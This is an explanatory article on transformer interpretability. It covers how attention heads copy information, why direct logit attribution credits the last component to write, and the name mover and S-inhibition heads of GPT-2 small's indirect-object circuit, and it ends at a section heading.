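# Attention heads that copy and move information: why circuit studies credit them for content stored elsewhere

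## How a transformer moves information, and what it means to store it

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting one small piece at a time. Most are transformers, which stack many layers of two types: attention layers, each made up of several attention heads, and MLP layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour by how these parts work. They often find that a few attention heads account for most of an answer. Those heads often do not store the answer themselves, because an attention head mainly carries material from one place in the text to another.

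### From tokens to logits

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one in an embedding table. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. A layer reads from this sum and adds its own output to it. What it adds stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it by adding the negative.

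An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies the result by a second matrix and adds the product back to the same position. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains why many researchers compare this to looking something up in a memory. Each column of the first matrix acts as a detector for some pattern in the incoming vector, and the matching row of the second matrix is the vector that the layer adds when the pattern occurs. In an idealised example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), a detector for the Golden Gate Bridge causes the layer to add a vector that stands for "in San Francisco".

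After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. Multiplication by a matrix distributes over a sum, so the logits are themselves a sum with one term per component:

logits = (embedding + all head outputs + all MLP outputs) · W_U

where every vector is the one at the final position. Direct logit attribution, a common way of giving components credit for an answer, ranks them by these terms. A normalisation step just before the unembedding rescales the whole sum, so the split is exact only for a fixed scale. Many studies report a logit difference, the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's, which cancels anything that raises both equally.

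### The two jobs of an attention head

In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, a head's output at position i is

hᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W_OV

The sum runs over all positions j up to and including i. The vector xⱼ is the residual stream at source position j when the head reads it. Each attention weight aᵢⱼ is between 0 and 1, and the weights over all sources add up to 1. The OV matrix, W_OV, is fixed after training and is the same for every source.

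The attention weights come from another fixed matrix, W_QK. The head computes a score xᵢ · W_QK · xⱼᵀ for each source, divides it by a constant, and applies a softmax across the sources. So the QK matrix determines where the head reads, and the OV matrix determines what it writes given what it finds there. Elhage and colleagues show how separate these roles are with a thought experiment on attention-only models. If such a model is run once to record all its attention weights, then run again with those weights frozen, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

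If a head puts nearly all its attention on the token "Mary", and its OV matrix maps the vector for a name to a vector that W_U turns into a high logit for the same name, the head raises the logit of "Mary". If the token were "John" instead, the same matrix would raise the logit of "John", so the head doesn't need a separate entry for each name.

The formula also shows why a head's output is hard to interpret by itself. The source vector xⱼ is already a sum of everything earlier components wrote at position j. If a head's output strongly favours "Paris", the "Paris" part may have been in xⱼ before the head read it, or the OV matrix may have produced it from a part that meant "France". The head's output is the same in both cases, so it gets the same credit.

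Only attention carries information between positions. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) base their experiments in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* on this fact. A transformer with no attention layers could predict the next token only from the current one. Elhage and colleagues note that this is enough for pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama", but not for "The capital of France is". The model makes that prediction at the position of "is", and information about France can reach that position only through an attention head. Some head will therefore look indispensable no matter where the model stores its knowledge of capitals.

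A model could produce "Paris" by at least two routes. A head could carry "France" to the last position, where a later MLP layer supplies "Paris" and gets most of the direct credit. Or MLP layers at the position of "France" could add facts about the country, including its capital, and a later head could collect them, in which case the head gets most of the direct credit. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a head can draw only on what the source position holds at the head's own depth. If a later layer adds the capital there, the head can't copy it.

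### Ablation, patching and circuits

Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative and measures what the model loses. The crudest replacement is zero. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results with zeros in GPT-2 small (12 layers of 12 heads), perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant. They instead used an average over similar sentences with unrelated random names. This average keeps only what those sentences have in common, so a head's output still signals that it is a name but no longer which name. A large loss after ablation shows that the model needed the output, but not whether the component produced the content or passed it on, since ablating either kind of component would cause the loss.

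Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure in which the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwriting one activation with the saved one, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". This is repeated for every component of interest. Both prompts are English statements about where a landmark stands, so the method can find only components that respond to the difference between the landmarks. Swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about who leads which country would likewise miss any component that responds only to the fact that the answer is a country.

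The direction of the swap also matters. Patching from a working prompt into a corrupted one tests whether an activation is enough to restore the answer, while patching the other way tests whether the answer depends on it, and the results can disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda show that if the answer needs two components together, restoring either one alone changes nothing. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts, therefore goes too far in saying that an unchanged output means the relevant information was elsewhere. Conversely, restoring a late component can bring back the answer even when an earlier component was decisive, because the late component's saved output already reflects the work of every earlier layer in the working run. Path patching limits the replacement to chosen connections, so a researcher can separate a head's direct effect on the logits from its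 indirect effect through later components.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out some behaviour. Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph, with components as nodes and their interactions as edges, and test a proposed circuit by ablating components outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. Their circuit for completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" consists of 26 attention heads, and they did not ablate the MLP layers. A circuit that passes this test is sufficient for the tested prompts, given whatever the researchers left in place. Heimersheim and Nanda note that most studies do not claim to have found the smallest sufficient set of components.

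### Storage, presence and delivery

A model stores an association when its weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next, encode it. Content is present when it is available in the activations during a particular run. A component delivers that content when it writes it at the final position in a form that raises the answer's logit.

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) defines storage exactly. A fact set is a mapping from keys to values, such as countries to capitals, and a network stores it if it returns the right value for every key. For a network to be able to store any mapping from |K| keys to |V| values, its parameter count must grow at least in proportion to |K| log |V|, assuming a constant number of bits per parameter. With 200 possible birth cities, for example, each person's city takes log₂ 200, or about 7.64 bits, and the cities of 100,000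 people take about 764,000 bits.

The prompt "The capital of France is" doesn't contain the word "Paris", so some of the model's weights must store the link between France and Paris. "Paris" becomes present once a residual-stream vector carries it in a form that later components can use. The component that then writes it at the position of "is" delivers it. A single MLP layer at that position could both store the fact and deliver it, but the architecture doesn't require this.

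The Mary and John sentence needs no stored answer. "Mary" is present from the start in the embedding of the token "Mary", and a few late heads, which Wang and colleagues call name mover heads, copy it to the output. The weights hold the embedding of "Mary" and the procedure for picking the name that occurs only once, but no weight records that Mary gets the drink. Wang and colleagues filled their sentences with random names, and GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the other in 99.3% of 100,000 cases. A general procedure explains this result far better than a list of memorized answers.

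Patching an activation gives evidence about what information is present in it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) experimented with causal tracing, a form of patching that restores activations in a run with a garbled subject. They concluded that causal tracing addresses where a model's representations carry a fact during a run, which is a separate question from which weights to change to alter that fact.

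### Where delivered content comes from

The prompt is the simplest source. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, gave two small Qwen models the sentence "My dog's name is Pepper" and a question about the name, then ran the same text with "Rocky" in place of "Pepper". Patching the residual stream at the position of "Pepper" into the "Rocky" run recovered the whole shift in logits between the two names, up to the late layers, while patching at the word "dog" in the question recovered none of it. These figures are averages over only seven facts. On one of the models, Jumle also blocked attention from the answer's position to the name. This removed 59% of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt, and only when the block covered the last few layers. The rest of the benefit came through other tokens, so even content from the prompt can reach the final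 head through an intermediate position.

A model's success in recalling facts from its prompt doesn't show that its weights store them. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*, using facts about invented words. All four models recalled the facts perfectly when the examples were in the context. When the researchers instead trained the weights on the same examples for 2 or 20 steps and removed the context, recall never exceeded 5%.

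Earlier components can also compute content that the prompt does not state. In another task, Niu and colleagues define an invented word such as "brindlex" by worked examples and ask for the brindlex of 42 and 27. If the examples show addition, the answer is 69, which need not occur in the prompt. The weights may hold general knowledge of addition but nothing about brindlex. A head that moved the answer to the last position would be moving something that other components computed during the run. Earlier heads likewise compute the information that "John" occurs twice in the Mary and John sentence by matching one token with another.

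The remaining source is the weights of other components, as when an MLP layer writes a fact that a head later collects. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained small models on invented biographies. They drew each birth city, employer and so on independently of the person's name, so the models could answer only from their weights. They fitted a decoder at each depth and measured how much of the answer it could recover from the activations. In ordinary transformers trained on 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 biographies, the decoder reached half of its final score at 65%, 83% and 92% of the model's depth, respectively. The facts were in the weights all along but became readable in the activations only late in each forward pass.

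Massoli and colleagues used looped transformers, which pass the activations through the same block of layers several times, to separate what came from the prompt from what came from the weights. The activations distinguished people who were absent from the training data about as well as people who were in it, since the name in the prompt is enough to tell them apart. The activations grouped people by their correct attributes only when those people were in the training data, and even then the grouping accounted for a modest part of the variation. Training also affected when the answer became readable. In looped models trained to give the answer after every loop, nearly all of it was readable after the first.

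A fact that a decoder can read from a model's activations may still play no part in the model's answer. To test whether models use such facts, Massoli and colleagues took models that chain several stored facts together and replaced the part of the activations that encoded an intermediate entity. The later steps and the final answer changed to match the replacement, which is evidence that the models used the encoded entity.

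Researchers have to find out by experiment which weights hold such facts in each model. Beckmann and Queloz regard MLP layers as the main site, partly because these layers contain more than two thirds of a model's parameters, but they note that heads can also recall information through their own matrices. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared several model families and found that recall in Qwen-based models depended more on attention than on MLP layers. The formula for a head allows for this, because an OV matrix that turns "France" at the source into "Paris" at the destination stores the capital and delivers it in one step.

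## How direct attribution credits the last component to write

Direct logit attribution relies on the fact that r, the residual-stream vector at the final position after the last layer, is a sum of component outputs. Before unembedding, the model normalises r. In the common version of this step, it subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation σ and multiplies each entry by a learned gain γ. Only the division fails to distribute over the sum, because σ depends on all the terms together. The usual remedy, which *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) follows, is to hold σ at the value it had in the run under study. The credit of a term c for token w is then

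credit(c, w) = (c / σ) · (γ ⊙ u_w)

where u_w is the column of the unembedding matrix for token w, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The formula leaves out the subtraction of the mean, which researchers can build into the unembedding matrix beforehand. The credits of all the terms add up to the logit of w, apart from any constant bias. To split the logit difference between w and a rival token o, one uses u_w − u_o in place of u_w.

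The sum includes only what components add at the final position. It omits an MLP layer's output at the position of "France", so that output gets exactly zero credit for "Paris", even if the layer's weights store every capital in the world. The credit goes to whichever head moves information from that output to the final position.

A component can also get zero credit for what it writes at the final position. If its output is at right angles to the answer's column, the dot product is zero, even when the output changes where a later head attends.

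### A copying head in numbers

A small artificial example shows both kinds of zero. Suppose that the vectors for names are orthonormal, which means that each has length 1 and the dot product of any two is 0. Suppose also that the model uses the same vector to embed a name and to unembed it, and that the normalisation step changes nothing. On the Mary and John sentence, a late head gives 0.8 of its attention to "Mary", 0.1 to "John" (both occurrences together) and the remaining 0.1 to a word whose vector has no name in it. Its OV matrix multiplies any name vector by 5. If m and j are the vectors for the two names, the head writes

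5 × (0.8m + 0.1j) = 4m + 0.5j

at the final position. This raises the logit of "Mary" by 4 and the logit of "John" by 0.5, so the head contributes 5 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 3.5 to the logit difference. If the whole difference is 3.7, the head accounts for 95% of it.

If "Alice" replaces "Mary" in the prompt and the attention weights stay the same, the head writes 4 times the vector for "Alice" plus 0.5j and gets a credit of 3.5 for "Alice" over "John". The name it gets credit for comes from the prompt, since the head's weights contain only a rule for multiplying by 5.

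The late head attends to "Mary" because its QK matrix responds to a signal that an upstream head wrote at the final position. Suppose this signal is orthogonal to all the name vectors, so its credit is 0. If an experimenter deletes the signal and the late head then gives 0.45 of its attention to each name, the late head's credit becomes 5 × (0.45 − 0.45) = 0 and the logit difference falls from 3.7 to 0.2. Direct attribution gives the upstream head a credit of 0 even though that head determined which name won.

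The table compares each component's credit with how much the logit difference falls when the experimenter removes only that component. For the first row, the attention weights stay at 0.8 and 0.1 when the vector for "Mary" becomes zero.

| Component removed | Direct credit | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "Mary", at its own position | 0 | 4.0 |
| Upstream head that steers attention | 0 | 3.5 |
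| Late copying head | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Everything else at the final position | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The credits add up to 3.7, the actual logit difference. The falls add up to more, 11.2, because the first three components depend on one another and the model gives "Mary" the higher logit only when all three are working.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines these quantities using causal inference terms. Suppose an experimenter replaces a component's output. The total effect is the change in the logit when every later component recomputes its output. The direct effect is the change when all other components keep their original outputs. The indirect effect is the change when the component keeps its original output but later components take the outputs they would have after the replacement. In the example, the late head's effect is entirely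 direct and the upstream head's is entirely indirect.

McGrath and colleagues show that direct logit attribution measures a component's direct effect. Their derivation holds σ fixed and changes one term of the sum. Subtracting the old logit from the new one cancels all the other terms and leaves the change in the component's output, divided by σ and projected onto the answer's column. If the new output is zero, this difference is the component's credit with a minus sign. The method is therefore correct, but it measures only how far the logit would fall if the component's output disappeared and nothing later reacted.

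In most transformers something later does react. Ferrando and colleagues write out the logits of a model with one attention layer and one MLP layer:

logits = A · W_U + MLP(A + x) · W_U + x · W_U

A is the attention layer's output at the final position, and x is the embedding there. In the first term where A appears, it goes straight to the unembedding matrix, which is the part that direct logit attribution scores. In the second, the MLP layer reads A and gets the credit for what it then writes. Path patching can replace A in one term and leave it unchanged in the other.

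McGrath and colleagues point out that every change in the logits is ultimately the direct effect of some component. The credits can therefore add up to the whole logit and look like a complete account, even though they leave out the steps that produced the last components' inputs.

Holding σ fixed also introduces an error, because removing a component changes the length of r and so rescales every other contribution. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for every head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They subtracted each head's output from the final vector, recomputed the normalisation and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's credit. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the true direct effect. In a version of the model they fine-tuned with a constant in place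 of σ, the error was zero.

That 49% probably overstates the problem for studies that report logit differences. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, reports a logit of about −78 for the correct token in GPT-2 small. If removing a head changes σ by 1%, a logit of that size changes by about 0.8, but a difference of 3.7 between two logits changes by only about 0.04.

### Direct and total effects in trained models

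Measurements on full-sized models show the same split as the worked example. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined how DeepMind's language model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. It found 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) whose direct effects recovered almost all of the model's performance. It concluded that these components are probably near the end of the circuit and offered only preliminary evidence about where their inputs come from. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects.

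McGrath and colleagues compared the two measures for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family, on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. Early layers had a large total effect when their output was replaced, but almost no direct effect. In the last layers, nearly all of the total effect was direct, since few layers remained for them to influence.

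An earlier experiment on GPT-2 XL shows that positions with no direct credit can still strongly affect the answer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) used causal tracing on 1,000 factual statements. Garbling the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single residual-stream vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, brought back 8.7 of those points. Direct logit attribution gives that vector no credit in prompts where the subject comes before the final position.

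### Late layers and the size of a component

Some distortion remains even among components that write at the final position. Oskin trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and split it into 46,080 pieces, much finer than those most circuit studies use. Each piece is either one unit of an MLP layer or one of the 64 channels of an attention head. Every piece adds a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on the input, so Oskin could score heads and MLP layers in the same way.

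Direct contribution can be a poor measure of a component's importance. Components in the later half of the model had about twice as much direct contribution as those in the earlier half, but removing them did little more damage. When Oskin removed the top 16 from each half, the model's prediction changed in 32% of cases for the later half and 29% for the earlier half.

Oskin's explanation is that late layers write more directly in the coordinates that the unembedding matrix reads. Earlier layers write largely for other layers, so direct attribution credits their effect on the answer to whichever component writes last. The estimate of the mismatch's size comes from this one model, and Oskin notes that models trained by other groups do not always show the mismatch.

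How important attention appears also depends on what counts as one component. Oskin counted how many pieces, starting from the largest contribution, it takes to reach 90% of the total. With each channel counted separately, the median was 53 pieces, and 27% of them belonged to attention. With the 64 channels of each head added together, the median fell to 24 and attention's share rose to 45%. The regrouping doesn't change the model or the sum of all attention contributions. It merges many small attention contributions into fewer large ones, while the MLP units stay separate. A ranking that compares whole heads with single MLP units therefore makes attention look more prominent.

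A statement such as "this head accounts for 95% of the answer" also depends on how negative contributions are counted. In the worked example, everything apart from the late head added 0.2 to the logit difference. That 0.2 might be the sum of +6.0 from some components and −5.8 from others. The late head's 3.5 would still be 95% of the net difference, but only 23% of the sum of the contributions' absolute values.

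Cancellation on this scale is normal. In Oskin's model, the contributions against the predicted token added up to 20 times the net contribution in its favour. It took 53 pieces to reach 90% of the net total and 23,971 to reach 90% of the sum of absolute values. Oskin argues for using the net total because the opposing contributions are no larger for a token that nearly won than for other tokens, so they don't look like a rival circuit. Chen and colleagues, whom he cites, found that dividing by the net total can make a ranking no better than chance when a method repeats the division at each layer going back. That problem doesn't arise for a single sum at the last position.

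### Later components that erase or compensate

Direct logit attribution scores a component's output as if it reached the unembedding matrix intact, but a later component can cancel it first. Suppose an early head writes a vector at the final position that some middle layers use, and part of this vector happens to align with the answer's column in the unembedding matrix. The early head gets a credit of 2.0. Later heads then write nearly the negative of that vector, which frees the space for other information, and they get a credit of −1.8. The credits correctly add up to the 0.2 that is left, but a researcher who reads them head by head will think the early head strongly raises the answer's logit and the later heads lower it. If the researcher removes the early head, the later heads have nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by 0.2 rather than 2.0.

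Janiak and colleagues found a case like this in a trained four-layer transformer. According to Oskin's summary, later components removed about 90% of what one head had written, and the correlation between writing and erasing components was −0.70. Janiak and colleagues recommended using activation patching alongside direct attribution, but did not propose a corrected formula. Their example shows that the error can happen in a small model, but not how often it happens in larger ones.

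McGrath and colleagues found partial erasure in their 7-billion-parameter model. Its late MLP layers often lowered the logit of the most likely token. When the researchers removed an attention layer that had been raising this logit, the MLP layers lowered it less.

McGrath and colleagues also found that after they removed one attention layer, a later one, often only a couple of layers further on, made up for the loss by raising its own contribution to the same token. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Wang and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in GPT-2 small and suspected that dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, caused it. The model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

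A toy equation shows the difference between erasure and compensation. One component writes x, which normally equals some input u, and a later component writes f, so the output is y = x + f. If f = −x, the later component erases whatever the first one writes, and y is always 0. If f is 0 while x = u but becomes u when x is removed, the later component is a backup, and y is always u. In both cases the first component has a direct effect of the full size of x, but removing it doesn't change y. A researcher who sees only high credit and no loss on removal therefore can't tell whether the later component cancelled the first one's output in the normal run or replaced it only after the removal.

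Trained models compensate only partly. In the middle layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, the backup layers and the weaker erasure together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Oskin's model recovered somewhat less. When he removed the 4, 16 or 64 pieces with the highest credit, the answer's logit fell by 42%, 50% and 47%, respectively, of the sum of those pieces' contributions.

A small drop in performance when a component is ablated may mean that the component contributed little or that other components replaced it. Direct attribution measures the component's direct contribution in the intact model, before any backup compensates. Ablation alone doesn't provide this information, so it isn't simply a more accurate version of direct attribution.

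### What direct credit identifies correctly

Despite these distortions, high credit is a good guide to which components write the answer. In Oskin's model, removing the 128 pieces with the highest credit changed nearly every prediction, while removing 128 random pieces changed at most 5%. A piece's credit also correlated with the damage from removing it alone, at 0.60. Removing a piece with less than 5% of the total credit did about a third of a logit of damage, and removing one with more than 15% did more than two logits.

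These tests don't cover components that act only through others, because such components get no direct credit and so don't appear in the ranking Oskin used to choose what to remove. When he traced the credited pieces' inputs backward, the set grew from a few dozen pieces to between 1% and 3% of the whole, depending on the model.

Direct attribution is most reliable when researchers use it to form a hypothesis about what a component writes and then test that hypothesis by ablation. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) does this with a transformer that fills in Sudoku grids. Projecting one head's output onto the vocabulary showed that it lowered the logits of digits already present in certain columns and raised the logits of digits still missing from them. When the researchers replaced the head's output with its average, the logits of illegal digits in those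 columns rose. Together, these results support the claim that the head writes a constraint. The head gets the digits it excludes from earlier moves in the prompt.

The method can also show where to intervene. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, studied prompts in which an instruction from the system's operator conflicts with one from the user, such as "answer in English" against "answer in French". They split each head's credit for the first word of the reply by source token and selected the heads through which the user's instruction contributed more than the operator's. They then scaled up what those heads read from the operator's instruction and scaled down what they read from the user's. In one test with Llama-3.1-70B, the share of replies that followed the operator rose from 4.9% to 92.0%. These heads therefore strongly influence the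 reply, but both instructions come from the prompt.

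## Name mover heads: what they copy and what chooses the name

The name mover heads of GPT-2 small are the best-known heads that copy a word from the prompt to the output. Wang and colleagues found them by working backwards from the logits on one task, indirect object identification (IOI). In the Mary and John sentence, the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong one is "John", the subject, which occurs twice.

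The researchers generated such prompts from 15 templates, each with the first two names in either order, and drew the names from a list of 100. Across 100,000 prompts, the right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's by 3.56 on average. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, so the model also gave substantial probability to words other than the two names.

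One way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 small does roughly this with 26 attention heads in seven classes. The abstract published with the 2023 conference version counts 28 heads, but the classes in the full text add up to 26. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from 0.

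| Class | Heads | What the heads do | Logit difference without the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Write information about a word at the next position | 1.31 |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first | 0.60 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first | 0.97 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Lower the name movers' attention to "John" | 0.24 |
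| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the name they attend to | 2.11 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to | 4.07 |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Make up for missing name movers | not reported alone |

For the last column, the researchers ran the circuit by itself, replacing every head outside it with that head's average output. The complete circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. Name movers have the largest direct effects on the answer, but removing them still leaves a logit difference of 2.11 in favour of the right name. Removing the four S-inhibition heads, which act mainly by changing where the name movers attend, reduces the difference almost to zero.

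### Which heads write the name

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that write "Mary" at the final position. They tested each head in three steps:

1. They ran the model on an IOI prompt and saved the output of every head.
2. They ran it on the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", and saved the output of the head under test.
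3. They ran the original prompt again with that one output from the second run, held all other heads at their outputs from the first run, and measured the change in the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed removes any effect that the tested head has through them. The MLP layers were not held fixed in the third step, so a "direct" effect here includes what later MLP layers do with the head's output, which direct logit attribution leaves out.

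Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0, the three name movers, lowered the logit difference sharply. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so in a normal run these two heads lower the right name's logit relative to the other name's.

The result shows that the three heads' outputs depend on the names in the prompt and favour the right one. It doesn't show whether the heads copy "Mary" or derive it from some other clue, because either kind of head would pass the test.

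### Evidence that the heads copy

From the final position, the three name mover heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. Over 500 samples, the researchers found a correlation above 0.81 between the attention a head gave a name and how far its output pointed in the direction of that name's column in the unembedding matrix. This held for the subject too, so when a head attended more to "John", it wrote more of "John". We wouldn't expect this pattern if the head computed the right answer by itself.

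Wang and colleagues also tested what each head copies, independently of where it attends in a sentence. They took the residual-stream vector at a name's position just after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and converted the result into logits. This simulates a head that gives all its attention to that name. The copy score is the proportion of samples in which the name was among the five tokens with the highest logits. Each of the three name movers scored above 95% over 1,000 samples, while an average head scored below 20%.

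The copy score is the strongest evidence about the weights, since it doesn't depend on where the head attends or on which name is right. But it uses an early version of the name's vector. In a real run, a head in layer 9 reads that vector after eight more layers have added to it, so the correlation is still needed to show that the heads copy in practice.

The name movers also play a role outside this task. When the researchers gave the model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row, most of the regular and backup name movers raised the logit of the token that came next in the repetition.

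### How the model selects a name

A copying rule works equally well for "John" and "Mary", so something else has to direct the name movers' attention to "Mary". A head's output depends on the values it copies, the keys at the positions it might read, and the query at the position where it writes. Wang and colleagues had already explained the values. The keys at "Mary" were unlikely to matter much, because a position in GPT-2 receives information only from itself and earlier positions, and the second "John" comes after "Mary". The remaining candidate was the query at the final position.

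The researchers repeated the path patching, replacing only each earlier head's effect on the name movers' queries. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out. When the researchers patched all four together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers called these four "S-inhibition heads", where S stands for subject. The S-inhibition heads attend from the final position to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51.

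Automated methods can overlook S-inhibition heads. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) tested edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. The method gave these heads low scores, although they are the ones the circuit can least do without, and it lost some of them when it kept only a small number of connections. The paper's framework therefore uses the scores only for a generous first selection, then prunes what remains by a different method.

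### Reversing the choice

The S-inhibition heads could mark "John" with a token signal, which lowers attention to the repeated word wherever it occurs, or with a position signal, which lowers attention to the place where the repeated name first occurred, whatever name is there. In ordinary prompts both signals lower attention to "John", so Wang and colleagues built prompts that separate them. They ran the model on one of these prompts, saved the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads, and inserted them into a run on the original prompt.

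The table below gives example sentences for the six combinations. In the original prompt, Mary comes first, John comes second, and John gives the drink. Outputs from the sentence in the fourth row, for example, still mark "John" as the repeated word, but they mark the position of the first name, which is "Mary" in the original.

| Source of the S-inhibition outputs | Position signal | Token signal | Measured logit difference | Formula |
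|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John went, John gave | original | original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Alice and Bob went, Bob gave | original | unrelated | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John and Mary went, Mary gave | original | inverted | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John and Mary went, John gave | inverted | original | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Bob and Alice went, Bob gave | inverted | unrelated | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Mary and John went, Mary gave | inverted | inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 |

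The last column is the approximation that Wang and colleagues fitted to the measurements:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · S_pos + 0.99 · S_tok

S_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. S_tok is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the inverted one. The average error is about 7% of the normal logit difference. Inverting the position signal lowers the logit difference by about 4.6, more than twice as much as inverting the token signal does.

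All six measurements are above the values the formula gives, by 0.28 on average. A small preference for the right name therefore seems to remain regardless of what the four heads write, and the study doesn't identify its source.

When both signals point to "Mary", the logit difference is almost exactly the opposite of its normal value, because the name movers attend to "John" and copy it. The experimenters replaced only the outputs of four earlier heads, leaving the prompt and the name movers' weights unchanged. As in the artificial example of a copying head, the heads that are credited directly write whichever name earlier heads direct their attention to.

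In the second row of the table, the S-inhibition outputs come from a sentence that contains neither Mary nor John, yet the model still prefers "Mary" by 2.45. Those outputs can't have supplied the name, so the heads that select the answer in this circuit need not represent it. Their outputs marked a position to leave out, and the name movers copied the name at the other position.

### Where the selection signals come from

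S-inhibition heads don't attend much to the first "John", so information about its position has to reach them through the second. Wang and colleagues traced the values that the S-inhibition heads read at the second "John" and found two main types of head that contribute to them. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend to the word after the first "John", which they can locate because previous token heads have written information about "John" there.

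To see what these heads pass on, the researchers patched their outputs from prompts with an altered position signal. The logit difference fell at least 88% as far as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching from prompts that repeated a different name at the same position had less than 8% of that effect. These results suggest that the name's identity matters little through these heads, although *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) summarises duplicate token heads as passing on both the position and the identity of the repeated name. The token signal probably comes more directly from the second "John", whose own vector contains the name.

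The exact form of the position signal took longer to determine. Wang and colleagues lengthened the beginning of their prompts without changing the distance between the two occurrences of the subject, and the logit difference barely changed (3.56 before and 3.57 after). They inferred that the signal depends on relative position and probably reflects the distance between the occurrences. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's output into a small number of active features, on the attention layers of GPT-2 small. The features suggested that the signal instead encodes whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and".

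Wang and colleagues did not work out why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", or how the induction heads turn their input into a position signal. They also did not directly check whether the duplicate token heads' OV matrices copy position information.

If the model relies on repetition to rule out a name, repeating the right name should cause more errors. The researchers tested this by inserting a sentence that mentions the indirect object again, such as "Mary had a good day", before the clause in which John gives something away. The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned the subject instead, the logit difference was 3.64 and the error rate 0.4%, so the extra sentence by itself didn't cause the errors.

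But the model was still right in more than three quarters of the prompts where both names occur twice, which simple duplicate detection can't explain. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) compared the S-inhibition heads in the full model and in the isolated circuit on these prompts. In the full model, head 8.6 attended about equally to the later mentions of both names. In the isolated circuit, it attended to the subject more than twice as much, so its behaviour there is partly a result of removing the rest of the model. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 favoured the subject in both settings, which may partly explain why the full model still answers correctly.

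### Heads that lower the right name's logit

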